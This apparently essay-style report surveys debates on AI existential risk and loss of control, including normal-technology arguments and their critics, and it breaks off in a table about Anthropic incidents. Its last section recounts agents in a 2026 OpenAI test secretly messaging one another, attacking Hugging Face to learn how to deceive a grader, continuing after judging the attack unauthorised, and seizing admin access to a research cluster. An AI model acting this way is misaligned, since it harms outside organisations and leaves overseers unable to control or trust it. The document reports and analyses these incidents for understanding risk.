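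People can delegate control without being disempowered, as passengers do with pilots and patients do with surgeons. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people need to be able to challenge a system's decisions, change its objectives and replace it, but don't need to supervise its every action or understand its every part. A formal right to challenge, change or replace a system isn't enough if nobody has the knowledge or the alternative system needed to exercise that right.

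Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make this loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track which people and AI systems belong to the coalitions that can settle a question. For example, if AI systems hold three seats on a committee of nine that decides by majority, five of the six humans must agree to win without them. If AI systems hold five seats, the humans can't win without AI support even when they are unanimous.

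Humans could also lose control while holding every decision-making position, if AI chose which options they saw. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the subtlest danger, because people wouldn't know about the options AI had left out.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not get their power back. AI systems in control would have to decide to return it, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Of these, only the systems' refusal to give up control could block recovery indefinitely, because people can relearn skills and can pay high costs if they have to.

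Many gradual scenarios, however, don't assume that AI systems refuse to shut down. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a forum summary of a draft paper, calls this a critical gap. If every system shuts down when asked, it isn't obvious why disempowerment would be permanent. One answer is that nobody would dare to ask, because a country that switched off its AI first might fall behind its rivals, and a city might lose its food supply. But this standoff would have to last forever, and over centuries a treaty or a technical breakdown might end it. Permanent disempowerment is more plausible if the systems stop obeying, or if whoever still commands them uses them to stop everyone else from changing course.

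People would have a better chance of reversing the process if they noticed it early. Moon and Boudreaux point out that there is no widely accepted measure of lost agency. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. Each is hard to interpret alone. For example, a falling override rate might mean that people have stopped thinking for themselves or that the recommendations have improved.

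## The rival account: AI as normal technology

Every route to a permanent loss of control, sudden or gradual, requires AI systems to gain a great deal of power over the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think people will hand over that power slowly and keep the means of taking it back. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, presents a theory of what will happen instead of catastrophe, while many other critics only look for gaps in the argument for catastrophe.

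Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a major technology, comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect its capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. A forum post, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI could eventually replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word to mean that AI's effects will take decades to unfold and that people and institutions will shape them, as they did with earlier technologies. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities, because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis.

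### Why the effects should be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into useful products. Diffusion is the social process by which a product spreads, and it may require new habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws. A review in the law journal Jotwell gives the example of legal research. Building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden leap in what models can do wouldn't cause an equally sudden change in the world.

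Electricity followed this pattern. Its benefits barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-workers listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the health-software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was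 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its success in testing depended partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Danger also slows learning. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because companies couldn't let them learn by crashing. Ordinary office work has a milder version of this problem. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI would have to learn it on the job, sector by sector.

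### Power and control

Yudkowsky and Soares move quickly from a mind far better than ours to a mind that controls the world. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They point out that people today have vastly more power than people in prehistory, despite having almost the same biology, because of their knowledge and tools. Similarly, they argue, a more capable AI wouldn't automatically have more power, because people could limit what it has access to.

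There are therefore two ways to prevent a loss of control. People can stop capable systems from becoming powerful, or make sure that powerful systems have the right goals. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first is hopeless, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on limiting power through ordinary safety engineering. They want people to test and monitor systems, give them only the access they need, and be able to stop them or undo what they have done. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would end up approving decisions without checking them, or the company would lose out to a less careful rival.

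"AI as Normal Technology" expects markets to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. The paper admits that social media turned out differently, since its harms are hard to trace to a particular product. It also excludes military AI, which is a serious gap because armed forces may feel strong pressure to let the fastest system decide.

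On this account, people would usually notice a misaligned system early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Early mistakes would not expose a system that behaved well only until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", noting that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect it.

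### What it predicts for a planet's risk

If the thesis is right, AI doesn't need its own row in a table like Ord's. It may increase some of the risks already listed, for example by helping someone engineer a pandemic, and it will cause accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about social harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy, which they think are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. In the three-factor formula, they could accept that people will build highly capable AI and still assign a very low probability to it becoming uncontrolled.

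But knowing the median outcome doesn't help much in estimating existential risk, which lies entirely in the worst cases. Suppose you are 90% confident in the thesis and think that, if it is wrong, AI carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe this century. Even if the risk is zero when the thesis is right, your overall estimate is 3%, about four times the conservative ceiling on natural extinction risk. You would need to be about 98% confident to get below that ceiling. The essay gives good reasons to expect slow change, but it doesn't try to justify that much confidence.

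Progress in AI models isn't enough to refute the thesis. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Other evidence would count against them:

- Organisations quickly adopt AI for highly consequential tasks, before regulators can respond.
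- AI clearly outperforms trained people, including people with simple software tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The essay predicts that it won't.
- AI starts to improve itself without much human help. The guide acknowledges that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens.

They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, because the parts of their view depend on one another.

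### The AI Futures Project's reply

The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which disputes six of the essay's claims. The project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of Carlsmith's more pessimistic reviewers. It also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they expected the two sides to talk past each other, but their guide addresses several of the objections.

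The first dispute is about diffusion. The AI Futures Project argues that the essay looks at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying official software, when the boldest users will set the pace. Doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to approve ChatGPT before asking it for advice. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access isn't the same as use, and that what matters is how much people use AI and for what. The two sides cite very different figures:

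| Measure | Result | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who used generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Share of US work hours this amounted to | 0.5–3.5% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Legal professionals using AI, change over one year | 19% to 79% | AI Futures Project |
| Government employees using AI daily or several times a week | 51% | AI Futures Project |
| Doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% | AI Futures Project |
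| Doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, 2024 | 12%, up from 11% in 2023 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| ChatGPT users who used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after release | under 1% | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The figures for doctors are hard to reconcile, probably because they reflect different questions, but most of the other figures are compatible. Many people had tried AI, but few had reorganised their work around it. Even 3.5% of a 40-hour week is only 84 minutes.

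For existential risk, though, average use may be the wrong measure. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works, with little regulation and plenty of expertise. If the danger comes from a system inside one of these companies, another twenty years' delay in hospitals doesn't reduce it. This is the reply's strongest point, and evidence about adoption in the wider economy can't answer it.

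The two sides also disagree about what the slow progress of self-driving cars shows. Because a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, the AI Futures Project concludes that progress has been slow because AI needs far more examples than people do, a limitation that better AI might overcome. A commenter on the post objected that people may learn such skills quickly because evolution has already given them most of what they need. In that case, more efficient learning alone may not allow AI to catch up.

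This reflects a larger disagreement about self-improvement. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would make most claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. This is convincing for medicine, where clinical trials take years however clever the drug's designer is, but less convincing for harmful actions. An AI trying to break into computers or deceive people wouldn't need a clinical trial, and it could ignore many of the rules that slow down legitimate users.

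Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is too poorly defined for "superintelligence" to mean much. The AI Futures Project replies that size is also hard to define across different shapes, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. It also sees no reason to think people are close to the limit in forecasting, because the best forecasts have kept improving, from those of professional pundits to those of superforecasters to weighted averages of many predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that these gains came from training and tools, which supports their view that human ability isn't fixed by biology. They add that people who use AI will improve as AI does.

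That response makes it very hard for AI to outperform people, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people who use it. The comparison is informative only while the person contributes something. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If the same became true of running a company or planning a war, people assisted by AI would still perform as well as AI alone, but they would no longer be making the decisions.

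The AI Futures Project compares control to computer security, borrowing a joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but nothing will protect you from a determined intelligence agency. Organisations that face such agencies therefore also check their own people's loyalty, which corresponds to alignment in this analogy. The group accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and even in its own scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity more time. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. Both sides could be right about the systems they have in mind, so the dispute is largely about how capable AI will become.

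The last two objections are about priorities. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and the AI Futures Project replies that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. The group also complains that Narayanan and Kapoor won't say when their forecast stops applying. It takes their comparison with the first Industrial Revolution, when nobody could usefully have predicted electricity, to suggest a gap of 50 to 100 years. It thinks a crisis that far off would still be worth preparing for, as climate change was decades ago. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only to people who already share the other worldview.

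### What both sides accept

In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if developers build and deploy such AI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think AI could become that capable only by learning slowly from real-world use.

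Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and they think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control depends on people restricting AI's power, but nobody has yet guaranteed the restrictions that both sides support.

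If both theories predict gradual change until strong AGI arrives, a year of gradual change is weak evidence for one over the other.

### How the predictions look in 2026

Employment has mostly followed the normal pattern. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Thompson reported in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that economic growth was average and US unemployment was below 5%. Jobs and wages were rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still couldn't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. These figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now. But overall unemployment can stay low while particular professions stop hiring, and the AI Futures Project didn't predict a collapse in employment before strong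 AGI.

Evidence on adoption is harder to interpret. In July Thomas (2026), in *Is AI the most rapidly adopted technology ever?*, argued that no technology had spread faster, and a historian of technology at the University of Kansas said the same of that state. In September Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, called AI "a rounding error in everyday life". In November Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described the latest conclusion of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, that the technology "is not yet paying its way". As in 2025, the disagreement is partly about whether to count users or effects. The prediction of slow economic effects has held so far, but AI companies, where slow diffusion would matter most for existential risk, have adopted AI much faster and already use it heavily in their own research.

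Performance on long tasks partly supports both sides. On METR's original chart, the length of tasks AI can complete increases eightfold each year. That is very rapid progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor had expected capabilities to grow and benchmarks to exaggerate their practical value. Naam's data from inside two leading companies support their expectation about benchmarks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The rejections are direct evidence that the agents couldn't yet do the whole job of an AI researcher, but weaker evidence against rapid self-improvement, which doesn't require full automation.

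The year's mathematical results are more awkward for both camps. In a joint statement, the two camps predicted that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Ten months later, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One could argue that this wasn't independent scientific discovery, because people chose the problem and mathematics is unusually easy to check. Even so, the result already casts doubt on a forecast that was meant to hold for more than three years.

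Some evidence also counts against the two specific predictions about human limits. By mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models were better than the median member of the public at forecasting. They still trailed superforecasters by about 20%, but would catch up by mid-2027 on a straight-line projection. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about the people it was trying to convince. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so this doesn't show that AI can persuade them to act against their own interests.

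Narayanan and Kapoor now emphasise self-improvement more than they did in 2025, when they thought that AI developers were nowhere close to it and that it barely deserved discussion. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. By November, Kapoor and colleagues had founded a research organisation whose main aims include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but their thesis now explicitly depends on there being no such discontinuity, the possibility that most worries the AI Futures Project.

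The claim about control has been only partly tested. The 2026 break-ins, which Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in a September essay, show that developers don't always apply the restrictions the thesis depends on. The attack on Hugging Face also began during a developer's own testing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deployment. Better monitoring and tighter access might well have prevented it, as they would expect. No one has yet had to contain a system far more capable than the people and tools guarding it, so the part of the thesis that matters most for extinction remains untested.

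## The charge that the concern is speculation

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and many critics say much the same. "Speculative" can mean that nobody can test the claim, that it rests on unstated assumptions, that it distracts from the harm AI does now, or that AI companies promote it because it helps them sell. Only the first two complaints bear directly on whether the danger is real, since talk of extinction could distract people and help companies sell even if the danger were real.

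### Can anyone test the claim?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, make the best case that the concern can't be tested. Their target is Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They don't demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists, but they argue that a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals should also let us predict how today's systems behave. If the theory has consequences only for superintelligence, nobody can check it in time.

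Defenders of the concern usually reply that a claim can be hard to test and still be true, and that the optimists' view is also hard to test, since both sides expect no takeover this year. That is fair, but it gives neither side a reason to be nearly certain.

An observation should change your mind only if one hypothesis makes it more likely than the other:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | danger) / P(observation | no danger)

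Hardly anyone expected AI to have taken over by now, so the fact that it hasn't is only weak evidence against the danger. The behaviour of weaker systems is better evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that today's agents would be 90% likely to break rules to finish their tasks if it is real and 30% likely if it isn't. Seeing them break rules should raise your estimate of the danger from 10% to 25%, and seeing them behave well should lower it to under 2%.

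The claim becomes untestable if its supporters treat bad behaviour as evidence of bad goals and good behaviour as evidence that the AI is hiding them. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they say that a dangerous system would behave well in tests. To keep the claim testable, they would have to say what evidence would reassure them, such as a reliable inspection of a model's internals that found no hidden aims.

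An untestable claim is different from a claim with no evidence. You could investigate whether a secret superintelligence already runs the stock market, but there is no reason to believe one does. A third kind, the conditional claim, says what will happen if other things happen first, and people can often test some of those steps in advance.

*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The disaster is a good example of how people can have evidence of a danger without large trials. Six months before the launch, engineers who had evidence about the rubber seals in the booster rockets warned that the seals could fail and kill people. When the forecast for the launch was below freezing, they argued for hours for a delay. NASA launched anyway, and all seven crew members died.

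The case for AI risk is also a conditional claim with evidence for some of its steps. There is much less evidence for its later steps than the engineers had for their claim, because they had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence.

Price argues more broadly that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before we can ignore it. He suggests commercial flying, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny, but sceptics doubt those estimates. His principle is a good reason to investigate a warning, though it can't show that the warning is right.

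### What evidence exists for each link

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (November 2025) examined the chain from self-improvement to superintelligence to lethal misalignment and concluded that nobody had observed any of the phenomena it requires. The table compares his findings with the position a year later.

| Link | El Louadi's finding, November 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
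| Sustained self-improvement | None; gains level off after a cycle or two | AI companies use AI heavily in their own research, but people still direct the work |
| Superintelligence | None; models remain "narrow" | AI has solved mathematical problems that defeated generations of experts, but isn't far better than people at nearly everything |
| Strategic awareness | None | Agents plan long tasks and have broken into outside systems, but not to gain lasting power |
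| Lethal misalignment that nobody can fix | None; standard techniques keep reducing failures | The break-ins were real misalignment outside the laboratory, but they killed nobody and don't show that the problem is unfixable |

El Louadi was right that nobody had seen the complete version of any link, and nobody has yet. But partial evidence now exists for all four, and "narrow" no longer describes AI models that can write software, prove theorems and operate computers. Evidence is thinnest on whether people could recover after losing control, a step he didn't examine separately. It consists only of models, scenarios and historical comparisons.

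Some of his evidence was weak even in 2025. He points out that yearly research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us sceptical. For most of that time no machine could do useful AI research, so even a firm believer wouldn't have expected an explosion. The relevant record is only a few years long, and he concedes that data up to 2025 don't rule out a later acceleration.

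### Unstated assumptions

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and got 233 results. After removing duplicates they had 188, which they cut to 110 by reading abstracts and to 81 by reading the papers in full. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and what social and material conditions it considered. They found several common assumptions:

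- Humans and machines are rivals on a single scale, so an AI that wins games or passes benchmarks is on its way to overtaking us.
- AI will become conscious, sentient or self-aware as its performance improves. Some papers treat this as only a matter of time.
- Researchers can calculate the future. One paper speculated that language agents could reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe to about 0.05%.
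- AI develops on its own. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on.

Bareis and colleagues turn these findings into a checklist for readers, and add the question of whether a paper's authors have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. They conclude that AI catastrophes are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers need to prioritise.

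That conclusion goes too far. Weak arguments in many papers don't rule out a strong one. The search also covered only journal articles in the two databases, so it left out independent reports and books, including Carlsmith's report and Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The concern also does not require AI to be conscious. Carlsmith requires only that a system can plan and has a good enough model of the world, and Gowers's definition of wants leaves out feelings. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that whether AI is sentient is "not load-bearing" for his concern.

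The neglect of material conditions is a more serious fault. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a similar criticism using a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is what does the damage, the exposure is what could be lost, and the vulnerability is how badly the hazard would affect it. Benthall says warnings about AI usually make the exposure clear, since it is everyone's life, but leave the other two vague. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI researchers are not the experts on whether such a virus is possible. If it is possible, someone might eventually make it without AI, so we should invest in public health anyway.

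He is right about public health, but timing matters too. If a virus arrives twenty years later, vaccines might be much better. His formula is also harder to apply to an AI that chooses its own methods, though he reasonably asks who would pay for its computers and how easily people could sabotage its supply chain. RAND's study of extinction is one of the few to examine such questions seriously.

Unstated premises are common on both sides of the debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In 76% of cases, the argument depended on at least one premise the speaker had left out. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts rather than present facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree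 about the current state of the technology but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from its failures.

### Three popular arguments, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs and reconstructed them more rigorously. The Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. The Argument from Human Frailty is that we hardly need to study superintelligence, because we can prevent disaster by correcting ordinary human failings. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people can stop a dangerous AI at several points along the way.

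| Argument | Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Distraction | Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation as a result | They are prominent, but probably because of their existing power |
| Distraction | AI companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence |
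| Distraction | Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise |
| Distraction | These effects draw attention from present harms | Perhaps somewhat, but more attention to one risk needn't mean less to another |
| Human Frailty | AI threatens humanity only through human failings | True of some risks, but not clearly of all |
| Human Frailty | Reducing those failings would reduce the risk | Partly true, but people may not be able to reduce them enough |
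| Human Frailty | We have other reasons to reduce them anyway | Plausible |
| Human Frailty | If so, we have little need to study superintelligence | Not established |
| Checkpoints | A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints | Probably, but people disagree about which ones matter |
| Checkpoints | These include building it, giving it resources, automating the economy, giving it access to weapons, and leaving it running | Only the decision to build it looks promising |
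| Checkpoints | People can intervene at each one | Doubtful, both before and after someone builds it |

The political evidence behind the Distraction verdict came mostly from the United States in 2024. California's governor had signed laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. The verdict on AI companies holds up less well now. Alexander, who defends the warnings in an essay discussed below, wrote in October 2026 that the companies' statements had become much more dire. That makes it easier to argue that they steer discussion towards future risks, but it doesn't show that present harms get less attention as a result.

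To challenge the argument from human frailty, Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who each act sensibly but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the argument can't help us decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most may require studying the scenarios that the argument's defenders consider unnecessary.

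The psychologist Steven Pinker puts the checkpoints argument briefly when he says that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, and rival developers would have to stop together. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. Uuk works for that institute, which is relevant when weighing the paper's verdicts.

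Swoboda and colleagues argue that the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could hack its way to resources, copy itself and manipulate people. This partly assumes what critics dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep even a very capable system from gaining that much power. But even if people could intervene, the checkpoint argument doesn't show that they will.

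### Does talk of extinction distract people?

El Louadi makes a strong version of the distraction charge, arguing that policymakers waste effort on rules for machines that don't exist, while large companies escape privacy and competition law by presenting themselves as the only safe guardians of AI. The public, on this account, then accepts present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru have made a related charge. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated but didn't rule out catastrophe. The paper argues that wealthy countries' fears about the future can obscure actual suffering in poorer ones.

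Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings.

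| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels are adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the distraction charge, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. In that study, participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

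This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it isn't direct evidence about legislators or research funders, whose time and money are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effects on institutions as an open question.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and policy, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners for stronger AI rules have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

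### Who gains from the warnings?

Serazio (2026) makes the most careful version of the commercial charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the warnings may be sincere and the danger real. But OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares at enormous valuations, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth the money. On this view, the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends them to. Marx (2026) is more accusing in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, arguing that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) combines the commercial charge with the charge of distraction.

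Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, discussed the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

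This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear to sell products. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries normally play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did, because frightening people invites regulation. But none of this answers Serazio, since a sincere warning can still raise a company's share price.

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to give its statements less weight as testimony, but not to think the claim false. The same applies to reassurances. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, and Barnett and colleagues also have a business interest at stake.

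In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains instead that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world. He is right that this assumption is unjustified. AI researchers are well placed to judge how fast models are improving and how reliably training controls them, but they have no special knowledge of whether a government would notice that it was losing control, or whether a society could recover afterwards.

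## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at a dangerous level. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was and when it might happen. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organisations or people without anyone's permission. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the attack on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

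### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI asked agents to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, known as the flag. The instructions allowed each agent to use only one particular flaw in the software. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into that way.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a safety organisation, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at another, Redwood Research. In five days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around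 95% were copies of an internal research model, and almost all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The agents quickly worked out what their flags were. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had found the flags, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, which was the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting what they already had.

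The agents cooperated extensively but clumsily. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others specialised in particular parts of the attack or risked failing their own tasks to test ideas for the group. But they also ignored each other's requests and interfered with each other's work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then carried on when another agent wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes.

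Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. But in about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none sent an alert.

The attack ended without OpenAI noticing it. Early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff started shutting the runs down after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Agents had built a similar message board during training in May, and one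 team had seen some of the activity, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know about it. Their repairs erased the board, and the agents soon built another.

The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, and they couldn't question the main model involved. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any. The number of agents and messages is therefore better established than the agents' motives.

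### Anthropic's four incidents and the British case

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found three incidents in July and a fourth in August. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model to find a flag in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
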